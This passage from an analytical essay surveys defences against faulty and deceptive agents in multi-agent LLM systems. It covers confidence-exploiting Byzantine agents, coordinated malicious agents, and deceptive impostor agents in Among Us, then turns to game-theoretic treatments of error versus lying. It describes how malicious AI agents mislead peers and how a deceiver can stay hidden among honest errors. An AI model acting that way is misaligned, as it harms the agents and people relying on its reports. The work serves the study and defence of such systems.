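Some systems ask each agent how confident it is and give more weight to confident answers. A malicious agent can exploit this by claiming complete confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent receiving an answer should score it instead. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, adapts the trimming rule of LeBlanc and colleagues from numbers to text.

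Each agent answers the question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It discards the neighbours' answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest and stopping at *F*, and revises its answer using the rest. It repeats this process for a fixed number of rounds. For example, if *F* is 3 and an agent gives its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, it discards the last two and uses the first two.

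Lee and colleagues tested Self-Anchored Consensus on competition mathematics with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three malicious ones. The honest agents started with 100% accuracy. After they exchanged answers under an earlier method that relied on claimed confidence, their accuracy fell to 10%. With Self-Anchored Consensus, it fell only to 93%.

The defence limits the harm, but these agents would have done even better without communicating. Weaker agents gained more from communication. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, honest agents using a small Qwen model improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, while those using a stronger model gained about three points. Communication also takes a lot of computation. Seven agents that exchange answers for six rounds make 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven if each answers once.

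Lee and colleagues distinguish faulty agents, which follow the procedure but make mistakes, from adversarial ones, which don't follow it. In their experiments, a faulty agent is an honest agent with a weaker model, while an adversarial agent replays a weak model's answers and claims complete confidence in them. The adversarial agent's wrong answers are therefore ordinary mistakes, and only its claimed confidence is deceptive. When Lee and colleagues replaced faulty agents with adversarial ones on 30 mathematics problems, the honest majority's accuracy under their method stayed between 83% and 97%, with no consistent trend. An opponent that wrote plausible wrong solutions for a particular receiver would be a harder test.

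The method also needs agents that can recognise a good answer. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give low scores to its neighbours' correct answers, discard them, and keep its own wrong answer.

### Correcting messages sentence by sentence

Discarding a whole message also discards whatever is true in it. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR, a system that avoids this by checking each sentence separately. A language model marks every sentence in a message as true or false and gives its confidence in each judgment. STAR adds up the confidence scores of the sentences marked false to get a suspicion score for the sender. If the score passes a threshold, STAR adds corrections to the message before the other agents read it and excludes the sender from the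 final vote.

Luo and colleagues tested groups of three honest agents and two malicious ones on 400 questions from each of three sets, which covered general knowledge, common sense and logic. They used Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one version, the malicious agents worked independently. In the other, they read each other's messages and adjusted their arguments to support one another. The table gives the average share of questions the groups answered correctly. Challenger and Inspector, the defence from Huang and coauthors' 2024 study, has agents question and review messages.

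| Defence | Independent malicious agents | Coordinated malicious agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% |

Coordination made the malicious agents more effective, but STAR removed nearly all of that advantage. Most of the benefit came from correcting messages. Against coordinated agents, groups averaged 62.7% when STAR corrected messages but let every agent vote, and only 42.5% when it excluded suspects but left their messages unchanged. This fits Yan and colleagues' result that a false report keeps doing harm after its source is gone.

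STAR doubled the number of tokens (units of text) that the models processed, while Challenger and Inspector increased it by 40%. STAR also wasn't always the best defence, since a method that isolates suspicious agents did better with GPT-5-Nano on the logic questions.

Luo and colleagues report that STAR detected more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting. This figure doesn't count honest agents that the system wrongly suspected. The suspicion score is a sum, so an honest agent that writes a long message can get a higher score because the checker has more chances to find an apparent error.

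The checker also relies on its language model's existing knowledge, which is reasonable for general-knowledge questions but couldn't show whether a turnip had gone back into a bottle. When only a witness can confirm a claim, a confident correction might even replace a true report with a false one.

### Vague answers instead of lies

A sentence-by-sentence check also assumes that deception involves false sentences. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studied agents that had a reason to deceive but no script for doing so. The agents used Llama 3.2 and played 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, with four to eight players in each game. Most players try to complete tasks, while one or more hidden impostors try to eliminate them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and then vote on whom to eject.

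The impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers that left room for denial, and rarely made outright false statements. Agents used deceptive language more often under social pressure, but it was not reliably linked to winning. Impostors won most of the games, and their advantage grew with their number. The other players' chances depended much more on whether they ejected anyone than on how much they talked.

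This suggests that experiments with scripted lies may miss a common kind of deception. An impostor who says that several players were near the body may have said nothing false, so STAR would have nothing to correct. However, the result comes from one old model family, and more capable models may lie more directly or more effectively.

### Keeping a record of why beliefs changed

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking changes to an agent's beliefs, meaning the claims it stores and acts on. For each claim, the system records how strongly the agent holds it, how uncertain it is, what evidence supports it, how reliable the source is, and how easily emotional or slanted wording could change it. A filter blocks large changes that seem to be driven by wording and have little evidence behind them.

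At the fork, such a record would show when several messages naming the left road all trace back to the tow-truck owner. To judge an apparent consensus, the system checks whether the sources are independent, how good their evidence is, whether they seem to be coordinating, and whether they come from different parts of the network. False consensus is a danger in practice as well as in theory. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had used fake identities against a real software maintainer.

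A record like this would also help with the problem in False-Exit. If the record linked each claim to its original source, a system that discovered Hannah's lie could find and reconsider every conclusion that relied on it. An ordinary transcript contains the same messages but doesn't mark which conclusions depend on which reports.

The evidence for the proposal is still preliminary. Li and colleagues first simulated two kinds of manipulation, and their filter made both less successful. They chose the rules for how beliefs change in these simulations, so the results mainly illustrate the idea. They also tested a prototype on 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text. A language-model judge rated 67.9% of the responses unsafe without the filter and 8.2% with it. The filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases.

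In another 400 cases, the prototype cut the rate at which agents selected an attacker's tool from 6.5% to zero without blocking any safe tools. These tests cover unsafe responses and attacks on an agent's tools or memory, so they don't show whether the system can recognise a false consensus in a group. The filter's output also depends on estimates of how reliable and independent the sources are, which a patient deceiver can try to influence.

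## Telling honest error from deception, and the cost of misjudging it

More reports help the traveller when a sensor is faulty but not when the tow-truck owner is lying, and a fine can deter only the owner. The traveller therefore needs to know which kind of source he is dealing with, often when all he has is a list of reports that turned out true or false.

### Patterns in the errors

Four patterns in that list point to deception, though each can also arise honestly.

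False reports that consistently benefit the source can suggest deception, but honest error can produce the same pattern. Suppose the shopkeeper has given ten false reports, all saying that the left road was blocked, which sent people past the shop. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the shop, the chance that all ten would help it is 1 in 1,024. But a shopkeeper who honestly mistakes shadows on the left road for rubble would give the same reports. Checking reports from days when the shop is closed would help, because the shopkeeper could still be misled by the shadows but would have no motive to send people past the shop.

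Errors may also cluster on the trips with the highest stakes, or change when the traveller's defence changes. Suppose the traveller starts checking every report on trips with a stake of 10, and false reports then become common on trips with a stake of 5. Fog wouldn't cause that change, because it doesn't depend on which reports the traveller checks. An honest but careless scout may look harder when he expects a check, so fewer errors on the checked trips would prove little. An increase in errors on the unchecked trips is harder to explain innocently.

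Finally, sources that give the same wrong answer may not be independent. Honest witnesses agree on the truth because they all saw it, but they usually have no reason to pick the same wrong answer out of many. If three people say that the road crew needs 37 hours and the job takes ten, they have probably talked to each other or to the same person, who may simply be mistaken. When there are only two possible answers, all wrong reports agree, so the traveller has to check whether the sources are wrong together more often than independent sources would be. Two independent scouts who each err 20% of the time should both be wrong on 4% of trips.

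### A test on high-stakes reports

Suppose a source is known to be wrong on 20% of its reports in general. On 20 trips with high stakes, the traveller would expect about four errors but finds 12. If each report had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the probability of exactly *k* errors would be

C(20, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for 12 or more errors gives 0.0001, so independent error would produce such a record about once in 10,000 times.

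This doesn't mean the source is lying with probability 9,999 in 10,000. Suppose one source in 1,000 is a deceiver that lies on 60% of high-stakes reports, and the rest are honest with a 20% error rate. A deceiver is then three times as likely as an honest source to make a false report, and half as likely to make a true one. This makes a deceiver 3¹² × (1/2)⁸, or about 2,076, times as likely as an honest source to produce the whole record. The initial odds of deception, 1 to 999, therefore rise to about 2 to 1, or a 68% probability.

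A traveller who ran the test on 1,000 honest sources would have nearly a 10% chance of finding at least one that failed. If he decided what counts as "high stakes" after looking at where the errors fell, he would find suspicious clusters much more often.

Errors may also cluster on large loads for an honest reason. Those loads might travel mostly in spring, when melting snow makes the hillside hard to judge. The traveller can test this by hiding the load's size from the source on some trips, chosen at random. A source confused by snow would still be wrong more often on large loads, but a liar who doesn't know the load's size can't choose to lie about the large ones. The traveller would probably learn more from this experiment than from a much longer record, because it changes only the source's motive.

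### Hiding among honest errors

An owner can pass every such test by imitating an honest source. Suppose honest sources err independently on 20% of trips, whatever the stake. An owner who knows which road is blocked and lies on a random 20% of trips will produce the same statistics, so no analysis of his record can expose him. But he does no more harm than the hillside sensor. To gain more, he has to change the pattern, for example by saving his lies for large loads.

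The damage the owner can do therefore depends on which statistics the traveller checks. Counting errors alone would miss such a shift, but if the traveller checks large and small loads separately over many trips, the owner has to spread his lies between them. A clever liar can work out the limits of any known test, as the sender could with the alarm in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, but staying within them reduces his profit.

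A fair test also has to allow for bad luck, and a liar can exploit that allowance. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, worked out how large the allowance should be. In his model, a person chooses whether to commit a harmful act. If they refrain, the act still happens by accident with a known probability α. Society sees the act but not the intention, and either punishes or acquits. The table gives the payoffs.

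| What happens | Person | Society |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful act | 3 | 4 |
| Accident, acquitted | 4 | 3 |
| Accident, punished | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberate act, acquitted | 4 | 2 |
| Deliberate act, punished | 2 | between 1 and 3 |

Suppose α = 0.2 and the two sides meet only once. If society always acquits, the person acts deliberately and society gets 2. If society always punishes, the person refrains, because refraining yields them 2.6 on average and acting deliberately yields 2. Society then gets 3.4, so it does better by punishing everyone, including the innocent.

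With repeated meetings, society can use the person's record. Rubinstein's policy punishes an act only if the share of past periods in which the act occurred is above

α + √(2*k*α(1 − α) ln ln *t* ÷ *t*)

where *t* is the number of past periods and *k* is any number above 1. With α = 0.2 and *k* = 1.1, the margin above 20% is about 7 percentage points after 100 periods and 0.9 points after 10,000. It shrinks just slowly enough that someone who never offends on purpose will, with probability 1, face punishment only a finite number of times. The averages then rise to 3.2 for the person and 3.8 for society.

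If the margin never shrank, a cheat could forever offend slightly more often than honest people, and with no margin, society would never stop punishing innocent people. Under Rubinstein's policy, a liar can still tell about 7 extra lies in the first 100 reports and about 88 in the first 10,000. The number keeps growing, but as a share of all reports it falls towards zero.

This result is favoured by the model's assumptions that society knows the accident rate, that every offence does the same harm, and that both sides care only about their long-run average, so early lies and injustices don't count. A test of frequency would not catch an owner who needs to deceive the traveller just once, on a load worth more than all the others together.

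### Forgiving a mistake

An agent usually has to respond to a false report before it can tell whether the report was a mistake or a lie, and a response that suits a mistake may encourage lying. Game theorists study this problem in the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose Ana and Ben radio each other every morning about the roads. Each can send a true report, which counts as cooperating, or a false one, which counts as defecting. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better on any single day, but cooperation gives each of them more points over time if each responds to what the other has done.

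A player who uses *tit-for-tat* cooperates on the first day and then copies the other's last move. Two such players each earn 3 a day if neither makes mistakes. Now suppose each move has a small chance of being the opposite of what the player intended. If Ben defects by mistake, Ana defects the next day, Ben defects the day after, and they keep taking turns defecting. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or leave both defecting, and a mistake during mutual defection starts the alternation again. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves, and each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a day.

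Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. Grim (1996) notes in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* that any amount of noise eventually reduces two tit-for-tat players to the payoff of two players who choose at random, a result he credits to Per Molander. In experiments with people, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and they recommend generosity (*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*).

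In simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992, the most successful strategy was a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three. If 1% of moves go wrong, two players who use it average about 2.97 points per round, compared with 3 if they always cooperated.

One in three is also the largest share of defections that Ana can forgive without Ben profiting from a deliberate one. If Ben defects once, he gains 2 that day. He cooperates the next day, but Ana punishes him with probability 2/3. He loses 3 if she does, so he loses 2 on average and breaks even. Ana ends up 1.67 worse off on average and can't tell that he did it on purpose. If she forgave 40% of defections, Ben would gain an average of 0.2 every time he pretended to defect by mistake.

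The best amount of forgiveness depends on the other players. Grim repeated the simulation with 121 strategies, letting successful ones become more common. Defectors did well at first, but tit-for-tat had displaced them by the 250th generation. Increasingly generous versions of tit-for-tat then took over, until the only one left forgave about 30% of defections. But when players on a grid met only their neighbours, the best strategy forgave two defections in three. Always defecting against a player that generous would average 3.67, more than the 3 from cooperating, so this much generosity is safe only where few players try to exploit it.

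### Waiting, and punishing once

A player can also wait to see whether a defection starts a pattern. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, describe a program that learns the other player's habits and treats a departure from them as an accident unless it persists. They entered it in a 2005 tournament of 165 programs in which 10% of moves went wrong. At that rate, a game of 200 rounds has an 84% chance of two accidents in a row, but less than a 2% chance of four in a row. Their best version set its limit at four violations and came third. The two programs that beat it each had 19 accomplices, which recognised their leader by a prearranged series of moves and then sacrificed their own scores to raise its score.

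Au and Nau acknowledge that their program couldn't tell accidents from the deliberate defections of a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time. With each isolated defection against a cooperating player, the hypocrite gains 2 points and the other player loses 3.

A longer memory doesn't necessarily solve this. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) introduces a strategy that cooperates as long as the players' actions have been consistent often enough over their whole history. This should let it tolerate occasional mistakes, but a player with a long good record may also be able to defect deliberately several times before the strategy stops cooperating.

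In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), Murase and Baek looked for strategies that don't need to identify the other player's intention. They set two requirements: two players who use the strategy must return to full cooperation after rare mistakes, and no opponent may earn more than the strategy's user in the long run. None of the 16 deterministic strategies that remember only the last round meets both requirements, and only eight of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes one of the eight, which makes each player responsible for correcting its own mistakes by normally playing tit-for-tat but doing the opposite after its own error.

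Murase and Baek's preferred strategy, CAPRI, remembers three rounds. If Ben defects, Ana defects once in return, then cooperates again if Ben cooperated while she punished him. Over the two days, each of them gets 5 on one day and 0 on the other, instead of 3 on both. An honest mistake therefore lowers each player's total by only 1. A fake mistake does the same, so Ben has no reason to fake one. If Ben defects during the punishment, Ana keeps defecting.

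This would not deter someone like the tow-truck owner, who gains when the traveller loses, because Ana also loses 1 from a fake mistake. The guarantees also apply only when mistakes are very rare and both players agree on what happened. Ben may be sure that he sent a true report while Ana is equally sure that she heard a false one. Boyd and Mathew (2021) show that a third party who settles such disagreements can keep a form of tit-for-tat stable if the arbitration is moderately accurate, even when misperceptions are frequent or the arbitrator is biased.

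### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Even an agent that is certain an error was honest may have to punish it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that secretly agree to limit output and keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price means that someone has broken the agreement or that demand is weak. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

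Suppose each firm earns 3 a week under the agreement and 1 during a price war. A firm that overproduces for one week earns 4 that week but raises the chance of a price war from 2.5% to 15%. A ten-week war costs the firm 20, so the added risk costs it 2.5 on average, more than the 1 it gains. If the war lasted only three weeks, the added risk would cost 0.75 and overproducing would be profitable.

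If the threatened price war is long enough, no firm overproduces, and every firm can work this out. A low price is then evidence only of weak demand. The firms still have to start the price war when the price is low, because otherwise each of them could overproduce without punishment and the agreement would collapse.

In Green and Porter's numerical illustration, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The industry therefore has about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time in one, although nobody ever cheats. Green and Porter suggest that American rail freight in the 1880s may have worked this way. In their model, price wars keep a cartel going, though observers had often taken them as a sign that it was failing.

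Rubinstein's policy eventually stops punishing the innocent because his players care only about long-run averages. Green and Porter's firms value early profits more than later ones and react only to the latest price, so they keep punishing the innocent by mistake. The traveller would face the same problem if he had threatened to take ten days' work away from a guide for any false report. Excusing a mistake made in fog would be fair, but it would also give every guide a reason to lie when it is foggy.

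### Two kinds of misjudgement

An agent that mistakes deception for honest error will keep asking the liar, give the answers too much weight, and excuse the lies as accidents. Its losses will then come in the decisions that matter most. Mistaking honest error for deception may go unnoticed, because the agent doesn't see what it would have gained by trusting the source.

A traveller who mistakes the 80% sensor's errors for deception and takes the detour earns 0.3 per trip instead of 0.6. Excessive suspicion also explains why McEneaney and Singh's over-cautious controller did no better than one that ignored its observations, and it may be why language-model agents agreed less often when their instructions warned of malicious participants. Excessive suspicion can also end cooperation. If Ana and Ben each responded to a single defection by defecting forever, and 1% of their moves went wrong,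 they would cooperate for about 50 days on average. Over 200 days they would earn about 1.5 a day, half of what they could have earned.

How much evidence the traveller should require depends on how much harm each mistake does. The source in the test is either honest with a 20% error rate or a deceiver that lies on 60% of high-stakes reports. For each unit of stake, following it yields an average of 0.6 if it is honest and −0.2 if it is a deceiver, while the detour yields 0.3. The detour is better once the probability of deception is above 37.5%, so the traveller should stop following the source before deception becomes the more likely explanation. If the detour yielded nothing, he should keep following the source until that probability reached 75%.

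Punishing honest sources by mistake makes honesty less attractive. Suppose the traveller fines a source 40 after 25% of its lies and, by mistake, after 5% of its honest reports. Lying then raises the expected fine by 40 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 8, enough to deter a source that would gain 7 from it. If he fined 10% of honest reports or only 20% of lies, lying would raise the expected fine by only 6, and the source would lie. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, note that punishing the innocent and missing the guilty are equally bad for deterrence in the standard economic model, which follows Gary Becker's 1968 work. Courts nevertheless try harder to avoid convicting the innocent, which they explain by the cost of punishment itself.

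Some precautions, such as splitting large loads, make sense whether a source is mistaken or lying. Random checks do too, since they deter liars and show how accurate an honest source is.

### Matching the defence to the fault

The table lists the main faults, including constant bias, such as a clock that is always ten minutes fast. Averaging more readings wouldn't help, but subtracting ten minutes would. Subtracting a fixed amount fails against an innkeeper who responds by exaggerating more. The last column gives the signs that a defence no longer fits the fault.

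| Fault | Defence | What the defence assumes | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Combine several reports using Bayes' rule | The error rate is known and errors are independent | Conclusions held with 98% confidence are wrong much more than 2% of the time |
| Unknown accuracy | Plan for the worst case in an uncertainty set, or learn the accuracy from results | The set contains the true accuracy, or past and future reports come from the same process | Average results stay below the supposed worst case, or recent accuracy departs from the record |
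| Missing data | Treat "no report" as an observation | The agent knows why reports go missing | The state during silences differs from what the agent predicted |
| Constant bias | Measure the bias on checked reports and correct for it | The source doesn't change its reports in response | Corrected reports are still wrong in one direction |
| Some lying sources among many | Use a median, a trimmed mean or a vote | The number of liars is below a known limit, and no one poses as several sources | Many sources give the same wrong answer |
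| One lying source | Consider what it gains, check reports at random, penalise lies and limit the stakes | The agent knows the source's aims, can check some reports and can collect the penalty | False reports cluster where checks are rare or the gain is large |
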